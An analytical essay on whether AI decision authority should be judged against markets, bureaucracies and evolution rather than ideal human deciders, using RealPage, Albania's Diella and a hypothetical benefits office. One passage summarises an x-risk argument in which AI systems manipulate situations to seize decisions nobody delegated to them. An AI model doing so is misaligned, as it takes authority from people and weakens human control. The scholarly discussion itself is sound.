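# Judging AI decision authority against markets, bureaucracy and evolution instead of human deciders

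## The argument that no human was deciding anyway

Governments and companies have begun to let artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide, or help decide, matters such as rents and public contracts. A common objection is that no human then decides. Proponents of the baseline argument reply that in many such matters no human decided before either, because the outcome came from a market, an administrative routine, or a long run of trial and error that nobody steered. They conclude that AI should be judged against that process, and that its authority is often acceptable by that comparison.

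No one chooses the general level of rents in a large city. Each landlord sets a price for each vacant apartment, and prospective tenants accept it or look elsewhere. Many thousands of these decisions together produce the general level of rents, which largely determines who can afford to live there. Even Greystar, the largest landlord in the United States, with almost 950,000 rental units under management according to the Justice Department, can set prices only for the buildings it manages. A tenant whose rent rises by a tenth can blame the landlord, but the landlord will reply, often truthfully, that apartments now rent for that much.

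Software already helps set some rents. RealPage, a company in Richardson, Texas, sells landlords a program that recommends daily prices for their available apartments. Landlords do not have to follow the recommendations, Newsday reported. The Justice Department nevertheless sued RealPage, alleging that the program relied on confidential data from competing landlords and that some of its features limited rent decreases and aligned competitors' prices. The department said competing companies "must make independent pricing decisions". In a November 2025 settlement, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using competitors' nonpublic data to determine current rents, and a North Carolina judge has since approved the deal, WSOC-TV reported. Renters' class actions against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators ended in October 2026 with court-approved settlements of nearly $360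 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

Suppose a city goes well beyond RealPage and gives an AI system the power to set every rent. The system uses vacancies, incomes and building costs to produce a price list that binds landlords and tenants. A tenant may protest that the city has given up a human decision, since a machine now decides what she pays. Someone will reply that no human was deciding before, because her landlord followed the going rate and nobody set that rate. On this view, the city has exchanged one mechanism for another.

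### Deciding, advising and comparing

Decision authority is the standing power to settle a matter for others, rather than advise on it. Albania has announced AI in both roles. In September 2025 the government appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods and services. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) reported that Diella would award all public tenders for hiring private companies. That is decision authority, because the award settles which firm gets the contract. By 17 November 2026, when Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reported Diella's presentation of a new procurement model, the government was promising less. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, an Albanian government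 page, Prime Minister Edi Rama said that technology would support every link in the process but humans would still make the decisions. On that description Diella is an adviser. But in the same speech Rama said Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications and the evaluation of bids, and supervising the evaluation gives it some influence over who wins.

Delegation means handing decision authority to another person, body or system, temporarily or permanently. Rama described a delegation in 2025, when he told a party assembly that decisions on tenders would leave the ministries and pass "into the hands of Diella", as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. The step from taking advice to delegating can be very small. RealPage's program could accept its suggested rents automatically, and the settlement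 requires the company to remove this feature except for users who opt in manually, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*. A landlord who looks at each suggestion and then enters a price is taking advice. If he switches on automatic acceptance, the program's prices take effect without further action from him, and he has delegated the decision until he switches it off.

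*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses "delegation" more widely, for any case where someone adopts an AI's recommendation into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison of alternatives or little thought. This definition includes a landlord who clicks "accept" every morning without reading, whereas the narrower one excludes him because each rent still needs his approval. The narrower sense suits a dispute about who holds the power to decide, though the wider one is a reminder that a person can hold that power and hardly use it.

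A baseline is the arrangement against which one compares a proposed decider. For an AI that sets a city's rents, the obvious baseline is the rental market as it worked the year before. Someone who instead compared the AI with a rent board of elected officials could reach a different verdict from the same facts. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno treat the whole social question about AI delegation as comparative, and ask "relative to what baseline, for whom" delegation improves or degrades outcomes.

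An impersonal process settles outcomes through many acts or rules without anyone choosing the particular outcome. The French philosopher Alain described one in a passage that the engineer Edward A. Lee quotes in *Are We Losing Control?*. Boatbuilders in Brittany copied their fishing boats from other boats. A very badly made boat sank after a voyage or two, so nobody copied it, and Alain concluded that one could say "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". Builders cut the planks and crews chose which boats to sail in, but none of them chose the type of hull that the coast ended up with after generations of copying. A rental market is impersonal in the same sense, though it too is full of people.

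The human decider whom people assume for the sake of comparison is informed, fair and attentive, and has time to think, but people seldom meet one. A tenant who does not want a machine to set her rent may be imagining a landlord who knows the building, has considered her circumstances and asks a reasonable price. Her actual landlord may be a management company on the other side of the country. *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance* (Hughes, 2018) discusses a much more idealized version, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then steer the world accordingly. Nobody expects to find these idealized deciders, so the AI has to calculate what they would have wanted.

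### The argument in five steps

The baseline argument answers reasoning like that in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). According to this reasoning, AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions, so people will hand most decisions to them wherever competence matters. The systems will often be able to take further decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their superior decision-making will let them manipulate situations. And if AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.

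The baseline argument concerns the last of those steps, where the word "lose" implies that humans have control now. The argument goes as follows.

1. One should judge a delegation to AI against what would otherwise happen.
2. In many domains, what would otherwise happen is the result of an impersonal process and not of anyone's choice.
3. AI resembles such processes in the respects that matter, and does at least as well.
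4. People accept those processes, so to resist AI while accepting them is mostly status quo bias, that is, preferring an option because it is the existing one, beyond what its merits or the costs of change justify.
5. So the lack of a human decider is no objection to AI authority in those domains.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no single author states all five steps. Ben Garfinkel, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, and the economist Robin Hanson, on the blog Overcoming Bias, both argue that humanity was never steering its long-run future, which is step (2) on the largest scale. Danzig (2022) comes close to step (3) in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* by treating machines, bureaucracies and markets as one family. Coglianese and Lai (2022) apply something like step (1) to government in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* when they ask whether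 an algorithm would improve on the status quo.

The inference relies mainly on (1) and (2). If the right comparison is with what would otherwise happen, and no human would otherwise decide, then neither option has a human decider. The lack of one is therefore no reason to prefer either option.

Step (3) closes two gaps that this leaves. First, the lack of a human decider might be worse in one option than in the other. It may be tolerable that nobody chooses the level of rents when it emerges from thousands of bargains, but not when one machine sets it. The argument therefore needs AI to resemble the process it would replace in whatever respects make the lack of a human decider tolerable. Second, AI might produce worse results. A system that left apartments empty and families without housing would be a bad choice whatever had set the rents before it, so (3) includes the claim that AI does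 at least as well.

The first three steps concern deciders, and (4) concerns the people who object to them. Tenants grumble about the going rate but pay it, much as they put up with the weather. Many of them would object to a proposal that an AI set the same rents. Someone who has granted the first three steps may still feel that something is wrong with the proposal, and (4) offers an explanation of that feeling that gives it little weight as evidence. The word "mostly" allows that some resistance has other grounds.

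Much also depends on which outcome is meant. A landlord decides the rent of an apartment, within the limits of the market, but nobody decides the level of rents across the city. Similarly, officials choose the winner of each public tender, but the general pattern of which firms live off the state may be nobody's choice. Step (2) concerns outcomes that no one chooses, so the conclusion in (5) applies only to those outcomes. It does not extend to a jury's verdict or a surgeon's choice of operation, where a particular person or group decides and can say so.

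Applied to the tenant, the argument is that she should compare the AI with the market rather than with a considerate landlord. Nobody decided the market level of rents, and she put up with it. Like the market, the AI turns many facts about supply and demand into prices, and by assumption its prices are no worse. So the fact that a machine sets her rent is not, on its own, a reason to object to the machine. She can still object that the rent is too high, or that the company running the system has built the landlords' interests into it, because (5) does not address complaints about the result or about whom the system serves.

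### A weak version and a strong one

People who say that no human was deciding anyway may mean either of two things. The weak version is that humans lose less control to AI than critics say, because they had less to begin with. This version depends only on (1) and (2), because whether AI resembles a market, or does the job as well as one, doesn't affect how much control people had beforehand.

Lee states the weak version bluntly: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He rejects what he calls digital creationism, the belief that every feature of a technology results from somebody's deliberate design. After forty years of writing software, he came to think that engineers are more like agents of mutation in a Darwinian process. Their tools and the culture into which they release a product shape the outcome more than their own decisions do. Yet Lee does not recommend handing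 matters over to AI. He wants societies to nudge the process with incentives and penalties for both users and producers, and he thinks gentle nudges can redirect even something that is very hard to turn.

Someone can accept the weak version and still be hostile to AI authority. In *The Future of Human Agency*, Pew Research Center's canvassing of experts, Peter Lunenfeld, a professor of design and media arts at the University of California, Los Angeles, predicted that humans would not control important decisions in 2035. He said they do not control them now and rarely or never have. He therefore expected existing power structures to take control of AI from the start, and thought AI was likely to reduce human flourishing as long as profit drives those structures.

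The strong version is that people may give AI the authority because no human was deciding anyway. It needs all five steps and a further one, that no other objection is enough to rule out delegation. The conclusion in (5) removes only the objection that a human would not be deciding. Hughes comes close to the strong version in the case of government offices. He writes that bureaucracies are in effect already algorithms, created by technocrats, and that automating them "simply removes bureaucrats and paper". But he also thinks that bureaucrats, technocrats and algorithms all tend to serve the interests of elites, and he requires all of them to be transparent and democratically accountable.

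The two versions lead to different advice in the city with the AI rent-setter. Someone who holds the weak version tells the tenant that she hasn't lost her say over the city's rents, because she never had one, and may still join her in voting against the system. Someone who holds the strong version tells the city council that it may go ahead. Both will probably start by saying that nobody was setting the rents anyway, and a council member who agrees with that has accepted at most the weak version.

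## What makes a baseline the right one

Both versions of the argument start from step (1), that we should judge delegating a decision to AI against what would otherwise happen. Few people would dispute this in the abstract, but they compare a particular AI system with several different things.

An invented benefits office receives 1,000 claims. An ideal caseworker would get 20 of them wrong, because some files are misleading. The office's actual caseworkers get 120 wrong. On appeal, the office corrects 60% of these errors, or 72, leaving 48. A company offers an AI system that gets only 80 wrong, but its weaker appeal procedure corrects just 20% of them, or 16, leaving 64. The office is also losing staff. If nothing changes, it will fall behind next year, and the backlog will leave 200 people without money they are entitled to.

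This gives four possible baselines. The first is the ideal decider, the caseworker who errs on 20 claims. The second is the present arrangement, the office as it works now. The third is what would happen without the AI, which is the backlog, since the office cannot go on as it is. The fourth is the best attainable reform, the best thing the government could realistically do instead, with or without AI. Suppose that reform is to let the AI make the first decisions and have the office's own staff hear the appeals. If the staff catch 60% of the AI's errors, as they do of their own, 32 errors remain.

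| Arrangement | Wrong at first | Wrong after appeals | How the AI alone compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal caseworker | 20 | 20 at most | Worse |
| The office today | 120 | 48 | Better at first, worse after appeals |
| No AI, and a backlog | 200 unpaid | 200 unpaid | Better |
| AI decides, office hears appeals | 80 | 32 | Equal at first, worse after appeals |
| The AI alone | 80 | 64 | |

The AI does worse than the ideal caseworker, whether we count errors in first decisions or errors that remain after appeals. It does better than the backlog on both counts, since even if all its errors were refusals, it would leave at most 80 people wrongly unpaid. Compared with the office as it works today, the AI makes a third fewer errors in first decisions (80 instead of 120) but leaves a third more after appeals (64 instead of 48), so a minister could accurately say that it reduces errors and a claimants'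 lawyer could accurately say that it increases them.

### Real alternatives and ideal ones

The economist Harold Demsetz made the classic case against comparing real institutions with ideal ones. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), he complained that economists were presenting policy choices as "between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement". He called this the nirvana approach. He preferred a comparative institution approach, which compares real arrangements with each other. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, his target was the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets put less than the ideal amount into invention and had looked to government to make up the difference. Demsetz answered that a market's shortfall from the ideal is no evidence that a government would come closer to it.

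Demsetz thought the nirvana approach invited three fallacies, which the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes by name. All three are easy to commit in the benefits office. Someone commits the "grass is always greener" fallacy by inferring from the caseworkers' 120 errors that a machine must do better, without testing the machine. Someone commits the free lunch fallacy by welcoming the drop to 80 errors and forgetting that the office also loses its appeal procedure. An opponent of the AI commits the "people could be different" fallacy by imagining caseworkers who never tire or rush.

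A claimant who rejects the AI because an ideal caseworker would make only 20 errors is making the mistake Demsetz described, since nobody is offering her that caseworker. The AI's supporters can just as easily make it by comparing the caseworkers they know with a well-designed system that nobody has built. Demsetz may have made it too. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, points out that Demsetz's essay on property rights, published two years before his attack on Arrow, claimed to compare institutions but analyzed only one. Cole considers it a perfect example of the nirvana approach.

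The law professor Neil Komesar built a general method around such comparisons in his 1994 book *Imperfect Alternatives*. He argued that lawyers and economists concentrate on identifying the right social goal and neglect the choice of institution to pursue it. The candidates are usually the market, the political process and the courts, all of which are large, complex and imperfect. A law-journal review of the book, also titled *Imperfect Alternatives*, describes his charge of "single institutionalism" against scholars who assess one institution carefully and ignore the others. His example was Richard Posner, who he thought had studied how well markets work without asking how well courts would do the same job. Komesar also held that the vaguer a goal is, the more its effect depends on who applies it. He thought the elements of the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice were so loosely defined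 that the character of the institutions applying it may matter more than anything else. A rule that the state should support people who are "unable to work" is similarly vague, and a caseworker who meets the claimant could interpret it differently from a system that has only her file.

Shaffer (2013) adds that such comparison is empty without study of how actual institutions operate in particular settings. The benefits example supports this. The AI looks worse than the office only because the office corrects 60% of its errors on appeal and the AI corrects 20% of its own. No general theory of bureaucracies or machines would have supplied either figure.

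Demsetz's argument gives step (1) less support than it may seem to. It rules out the ideal decider as an alternative, but the other three baselines are all real arrangements, or could be. A proponent of AI who says that one must compare it with reality has not yet shown that one must compare it with what would otherwise happen. (The ideal does keep one use. Nobody can say that the office made 120 errors without some notion of the correct decision in each case.)

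The best reason to use what would otherwise happen as the baseline is that it isolates the difference the delegation makes. If there will be a backlog anyway, the office's record from last year is irrelevant, because returning to last year's performance isn't an option. But the people who choose the AI often control what would otherwise happen. A government that leaves caseworkers' posts unfilled for five years will produce a backlog, and almost any machine will look good by comparison. In 2022 the US Internal Revenue Service estimated that it still had as many as 35 million of the previous year's tax returns to process. Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai cite that backlog in The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* as the kind of delay that automation could reduce. They also report that the agency was trying to solve the problem by hiring up to 10,000 more employees. An agency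 that can hire may be able to avoid a backlog without AI.

The right baseline therefore depends on what the person judging can do. A claimants' group that can only support or oppose the AI should compare it with what will happen if the proposal fails. A minister who sets the budget should compare it with the best reform the money could buy, because choosing the AI means giving up that reform. Step (1) is sound for the group but too lenient for the minister.

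### A right to a better decision

In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai compare AI with the way people decide now, which they describe as already algorithmic. The human brain works through complex neural networks, and people deciding together follow the procedures of legislatures, courts and agencies. These human algorithms are also opaque and prone to bias. Coglianese and Lai therefore argue that it is unfair to judge digital algorithms against perfection, and that the practical question is which kind of algorithm will work better.

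In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) cite findings that decisions on US disability benefits vary markedly between officials. They also draw on studies of bail and cite an estimate that machine learning could help environmental regulators identify up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules when choosing which facilities to inspect. They still set two preconditions for automation in their Regulatory Review essay. Officials must be able to state the goal precisely enough to measure the algorithm's performance, and they must have relevant, up-to-date data. Even when both conditions are met, officials should test whether the system improves on the status quo.

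The benefits office could fail on either precondition. Its caseworkers' initial decisions were wrong in 12% of cases, so a system trained on them would learn to repeat many of those mistakes. Records that include appeal outcomes would be better, with errors in just under 5% of cases. Stating the goal is harder, because no system will perfectly achieve "pay everyone who is entitled and nobody else". The officials would have to say how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one wrongful payment.

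Coglianese and Lai count this demand for precision as an advantage. American courts require Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" when it delegates lawmaking power, but they have accepted one as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Machine learning, Coglianese and Lai write, works only if people state its goals with mathematical precision, so automation could make an agency more accountable. Language models have since loosened that requirement, because they will decide a claim on an instruction as vague as "be fair". But a vague instruction loses the gain in accountability, and the officials still need a precise measure to test whether the model does better than their caseworkers.

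In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq challenges the idea that people are owed a human decider. European data protection law already comes close to granting this, with a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decider: overall accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving their reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning about them, and effects on society at large. He finds that none supports a general right. Instead, he suggests considering a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He sees the proper limits on machine decisions as practical, and thinks such decisions are unsuitable where historical data are lacking, where there is nothing measurable to predict, and where the decision has an ethical element.

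In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Coglianese reads this as a case for a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. He adds that people who now wait years for some agencies to rule on their cases, or who get perfunctory treatment, might well prefer an automated system. Huq gives an example of how preferring human judgment can make decisions worse. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgment, which found them at a far lower rate.

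Huq objects to giving everyone a human appeal against automated decisions, because reviewers overturn right decisions as well as wrong ones. In one case he discusses, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance until a conscientious employee looked into her file. But he also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool made its predictions less accurate overall. And after the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, the differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines that most appeals against machine-assigned grades come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. If human reviewers gave in to some of them,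 the number of wrong grades would rise.

The benefits example may make appeals look better than they are, because it assumes that they correct errors and never create any. If the office's reviewers also overturned 16 of its 880 correct decisions, fewer than one in fifty, the office would finish with 64 wrong decisions, the same as the AI. Huq is right that one should judge the whole mix of errors and not a single moving case. But his evidence comes mostly from predictions, such as whether someone will reoffend, where the reviewer often has little to add. In a benefits appeal, by contrast, a claimant can bring a medical report that the first decider did not have.

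In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that deeply flawed human decisions don't, in general, show that machines would decide better. Decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which they say the usual comparison leaves out. Huq concedes that many of the tools governments now use are highly flawed, so his well-calibrated machine is partly an ideal for now. A government that relies on that ideal to justify replacing its caseworkers is also taking the nirvana approach, because it compares real people with an ideal machine. Coglianese and Lai's requirement that AI be tested against the status quo guards against this, provided that officials run the test before they dismiss the caseworkers.

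Unlike the baseline argument, Huq and Coglianese's argument is mostly about decisions that humans make today. They do not need step (2), the claim that no human was deciding, because they think it matters little who decides as long as the decision is good. If they are right, the lack of a human decider is a weak objection even to an AI that replaces a caseworker, and proponents of AI authority do not need to bring in markets or evolution.

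### Deciding when nobody is sure what is better

In *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026), the law professor Courtney Cox attacks the assumption that everyone knows what a better decision would be. The title refers to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary judge of superhuman ability. Cox argues that proponents of machines hold out the prospect of such a judge. They turn each objection about bias or dignity into a technical specification that a good enough machine could meet. That leaves open what the machine should aim at, and whether a machine counts as better if it does better on average, or only if it does so consistently or in the important cases.

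Cox's argument rests on what philosophers call normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do. A self-driving car might calculate exactly whom it would injure by swerving and whom by staying on course, and its owner could still be unsure which it should do. Cox separates this from two more familiar problems. One is disagreement, which requires at least two people, whereas a single judge can be unsure what justice demands. The other is the difficulty of giving a machine instructions that match one's wishes. In her example, children in a television show ask a robot to ensure that they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts them in the trash. The children knew what they wanted but expressed it badly, whereas a person with normative uncertainty does not know what to want.

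The usual response is to pick the most plausible objective and build it into the machine. Cox thinks this is irrational and gives two cases to show why. Both involve a robot judge whose designers are unsure which of two theories of judging is correct.

In her first case, the designers find one theory slightly more plausible, with a probability of at least 51%. That theory permits a ruling for either side, while the other permits only a ruling for the plaintiff, so ruling for the plaintiff is safe whichever theory is true. But a robot that follows only the more plausible theory may rule for the defendant, running up to a 49% risk of error for no gain. This violates dominance, the decision-theory principle that one should not choose an option that is worse in some possible situation and better in none.

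In Cox's second case, the designers are at least 90% confident in the favored theory, which recommends a ruling for the defendant but treats a ruling for the plaintiff as only a minor mistake. Under the rival theory, ruling for the defendant would be a huge mistake. The robot rules for the defendant, risking the huge mistake to avoid the minor one. If both mistakes can be measured on a single scale and the designers' confidence is exactly 90%, this is foolish when the huge mistake is more than nine times as bad, because a 10% chance of it then outweighs a 90% chance of the minor one. Cox warns that there may be no such scale, because rival theories often differ on how to measure mistakes. She writes that nobody has a general solution, and she does not claim to have one.

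The benefits office faces the same kind of uncertainty. Its officials know how many errors each system makes, but they may not know how bad it is to be refused wrongly and then paid after an appeal. Let an error that nobody ever corrects count as 1, and let an error that an appeal corrects count as *w*, a number between 0 and 1. Then the total harm is

- 48 + 72*w* for the office, and
- 64 + 16*w* for the AI.

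The two do equal harm when *w* is 2/7, or about 0.29. The office does less harm below that value, and the AI does less above it. An official who thinks back pay puts nearly everything right will keep the office, while one who has seen a family lose its home waiting for an appeal will choose the AI. A third may be unsure, and more data on error rates will not settle the matter for her. Comparing only first decisions sets *w* at 1, and comparing only the errors that remain after appeals sets it at 0, though few people who quote either set of figures would defend the value it implies.

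Cox would therefore ask how much to decide at once, which she calls the scope of choice, instead of whether human or machine is better. Someone can follow a fixed meal plan or order each dinner from the menu. Using a conventional AI system is like choosing the meal plan, because its designers settle many future cases in advance. That can be sensible, and human drivers also follow preset rules, such as not swerving for squirrels, because they have no time to reflect on the road. In court, Cox suggests, deciding narrowly may often be wiser, because hard cases are part of what courts are for and each new one may reveal a consideration nobody had thought of.

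Her objection is serious for the claim in step (3) that AI does at least as well, because someone has to say what "well" means and may have good reason to be unsure. But the objection's strength depends on how flexible the alternative is. A benefits office whose staff must apply a thick manual to the letter has also settled its cases in advance, and while cases sit in a backlog, no one weighs moral considerations at all. Cox also doesn't think that human judges are better at explaining themselves. She argues that a judge who responds rationally to her own uncertainty will often write an opinion that does not fully match her actual reasons.

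The objection is also weaker against systems without a single fixed objective. Cox describes research on machines that start out unsure what people want, act cautiously and ask questions. A benefits system of that kind could pass doubtful claims to a caseworker. It would avoid many of the errors Cox describes, but it would give up part of its decision authority to do so.

### Four questions for choosing a baseline

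None of these authors offers a procedure for choosing among the four baselines. The questions below draw on their arguments and the benefits example, and officials would do well to ask them before counting errors.

If a nameable person would otherwise decide, the right comparison is with that person as she is. Cox cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's "Ordinary Schlub Criterion", which says we should compare a machine with "the average person whom we are considering replacing". Step (2) also fails in this case, because a human was deciding. In the benefits office, a named caseworker refuses each claim, but nobody chooses which 200 people the backlog will leave without money. The baseline argument can therefore defend an AI that clears the backlog, but an AI that takes over the refusals needs a defense like Huq's.

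The right baseline depends partly on whether a process is valuable because nobody chooses its result. Suppose a city has 50 subsidized apartments and 2,000 eligible families, and it draws lots. The families who lose can accept the result because nobody passed them over. An AI that picked the 50 neediest families might distribute the apartments better, but it would also have judged every other family less deserving. Comparing an AI with a process like this means considering what people gain from having nobody choose, as well as the good and bad outcomes. A backlog of claims also causes delays that nobody chose, but claimants gain nothing from that.

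*Can those affected leave, appeal or reverse it?* Ways to escape or correct a decision are part of the arrangement, so they belong in the baseline. Leaving out appeals would more than double the office's apparent error rate. A tenant who can move to another landlord is better off than one under a citywide price list, even if the rent is the same. The delegation may also become harder to reverse with time. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that human behavior is not a fixed standard of comparison, because people change with the tools they use. After ten years of automated decisions, the office may have no one left who knows how to assess a claim, and the alternative to the AI will then look much worse than it does today. A delegation that is likely to be irreversible in this way should have to do better than the best attainable reform, not just better than the backlog.

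The right baseline depends on whether the AI would replace the process or work inside it. RealPage's program recommended rents within a market that kept operating, whereas the imagined city replaced the market with a price list. One should compare the process with and without the AI when the AI works inside it, but when the AI replaces the process, one must also count whatever the process did besides produce decisions. In the benefits office, the AI makes 80 mistakes at the first decision whether or not staff still hear the appeals. The final number of errors falls from 48 to 32 if they do, and rises to 64 if they don't.

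## Whether AI is an impersonal process

Step (3) of the baseline argument requires AI to share the features that make the lack of a human decider tolerable in the process it would replace. Several scholars have grouped AI with markets and bureaucracies, mainly because all three handle information in similar ways. But tenants may accept market rents because nobody sets them, and so nobody can rig them against tenants. An AI system could handle information much as a market does and still have an owner who can change the rents it sets.

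### Reducing people to data

Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues that machines, bureaucracies and markets form one family of artificial intelligences. A market reduces a house to a price, a benefits office reduces a claimant to ticked boxes on a form, and an image-recognition program reduces a photograph to pixels. Each finds patterns in these narrow inputs without identifying what causes the patterns. Danzig compares this to reading a barometer, since a falling barometer predicts rain but does not cause it. Humans also look for causes. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses but did not understand why. Isaac Newton explained it about two-thirds of a century later.

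These methods make all three systems opaque. So many inputs go into a price that nobody can trace it back to them, and Danzig observes that people would not need markets if they could predict them. How much this opacity matters depends on a person's position in relation to the system, and Danzig distinguishes four positions. In the city with the AI rent-setter, the tenant is a *subject*, someone the system assesses. Danzig thinks that when subjects complain that they cannot understand a system, their real grievance is that it does not understand them. Callers, for example, do not care how an automated phone menu works until it has no option for their problem. A landlord who looks up a price and charges it is a *user*, and needs to understand the system about as well as a driver needs to understand an automatic gearbox. A housing official who combines the system's price with facts it lacks,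 such as a leaking roof, is a *partner*, and has to know when to distrust the price.

The city's auditor is an *overseer*, who must find out how the whole system works and where it could fail, and opacity is a serious obstacle to that. Danzig recalls that many people blamed the 2008 financial crisis on opaque mortgage securities, and that new regulation followed. The people who tolerate opaque prices are mostly subjects and users, but the city would also need partners and overseers to tolerate an opaque rent-setter. People's tolerance of opaque prices therefore lends little support to using one.

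Danzig wrote in January 2022, based his account on the deep-learning systems of the time, and thought that only humans had insight into causes. Today's language models can read a tenant's letter about her leaking roof and explain why a leak makes an apartment worth less. The first two of his shared traits, narrow inputs and patterns found without understanding causes, now describe AI less well than they describe a market, but the trait of opacity still fits AI.

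The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, attribute AI's resemblance to markets and bureaucracies to coarse-graining, which means representing something complex by a few of its features and discarding the rest. Better models still do this. Macaques do it when they signal submission to one another. The signals add up to a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so no monkey has to remember every fight. Large societies have to summarize relations among millions of strangers, and they use prices, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, and categories such as those in a census. A language model is a coarse-graining of a huge body of text. Farrell and Shalizi call all of these social technologies, meaning systematic ways of reorganizing relations among people.

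Every coarse-graining loses information, and the loss can favor one side. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect each load. The elevator owners who bought from farmers could mix good grain with poorer grain until the mixture barely qualified for a more lucrative grade. Farmers felt that someone was stealing from them but struggled to explain how, because the grades looked like a technical matter. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar trouble with AI, where the discarded information may be even harder to describe. AI could therefore belong in the same family as markets without being neutral.

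### Cultures, markets and agents

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, call the discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". Farrell and Shalizi's later essay describes it as a category error, like asking what a library wants. On this view, agents perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and form new goals, whereas a large model reorganizes what people with those abilities have produced. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, had already grouped language models with markets and bureaucracies as systems incapable of "making choices on their own behalf".

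If this is right, an AI that sets rents is no more a decider than the market was, which step (3) requires. But Farrell and colleagues do not use their argument to defend AI authority. They want researchers to study who gains and loses from AI, and they warn that concentrated power may let the models' owners take the benefits at other people's expense.

In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) objects to using individual human cognition as the standard for AI. He argues that much of human intelligence is social and cultural in origin. A person who talks to a language model is implicitly dealing with the vast number of people whose writing went into it, so comparing the model to a culture is as valid as comparing it to a person. Jordan prefers to compare the AI systems now emerging to a market.

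In Jordan's markets, however, AI systems are participants alongside people, and he expects participants to have interests of their own. He warns that whoever supplies a model may deliberately bias its answers. He proposes, in part, that users check a model against facts they have gathered themselves. For example, AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins, can be overconfident about kinds of protein that laboratories have seldom measured, and scientists can correct for this with their own measurements. Jordan thinks that a supplier who knows users will check has less reason to slant the results. This is a good argument for judging an AI together with the arrangement around it, but it doesn't make a single model impersonal. Unlike the AI systems in Jordan's markets, the city's rent-setter would have replaced all the other traders.

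### Three marks of an impersonal process

Two systems can handle information in the same way without giving people the same reasons to accept them. Three features are more closely tied to those reasons. A process is impersonal to the extent that nobody intended the particular outcome, there is nobody to ask for the reasons behind it, and nobody can redirect it at will. Losing a housing lottery is easier to accept because nobody intended that particular result. Having nobody to ask is often a drawback, but it also means that nobody is withholding an explanation. When nobody can redirect a process, nobody can turn it against a particular tenant or sell her a better result.

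Here is how six cases compare.

| Case | Did anyone intend the particular outcome? | Is there anyone to ask for reasons? | Can anyone redirect it at will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public lottery | No | No | No |
| Market price | No | No | Rarely |
| Fixed interest-rate rule | No | Only about the formula | No |
| Risk score | No | Partly | Often |
| Feed with adjustable weights | Usually not | Partly | Yes |
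| Language-model agent | Not unless the agent counts as someone | Yes, but the answer may be unreliable | Yes |

City officials can explain why they held a lottery for subsidized apartments, but not why one family won, because there is no reason. In the table, "market price" means the general level of rents, since each landlord can explain his own price. Sellers who act together can sometimes move that level, which is why the Justice Department worried about competitors aligning their prices through RealPage. A government can also move it with taxes or rent control, but has to do so publicly.

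Suppose a law sets the central bank's interest rate at one percentage point above last year's inflation. If inflation was 3%, the rate is 4%, and a homeowner whose mortgage becomes more expensive cannot blame the bank's governor. The lawmakers are accountable for the policy because they chose the formula and could foresee that higher inflation would raise rates. But nobody picked 4% for this year, and changing it would require lawmakers to amend the law publicly for every borrower at once.

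A risk score looks similar but is easier to tamper with. A statistical tool might use a defendant's age and past arrests to rate him 7 out of 10 for the risk of missing his trial. Nobody chose a 7 for him, and the designers can say which factors counted, though not always why each has the weight it does. But if the court detains people who score 8 or more, whoever controls that threshold could have him detained by lowering it to 7. A published law that fixed the threshold and the factors would make the score much more like the interest-rate rule.

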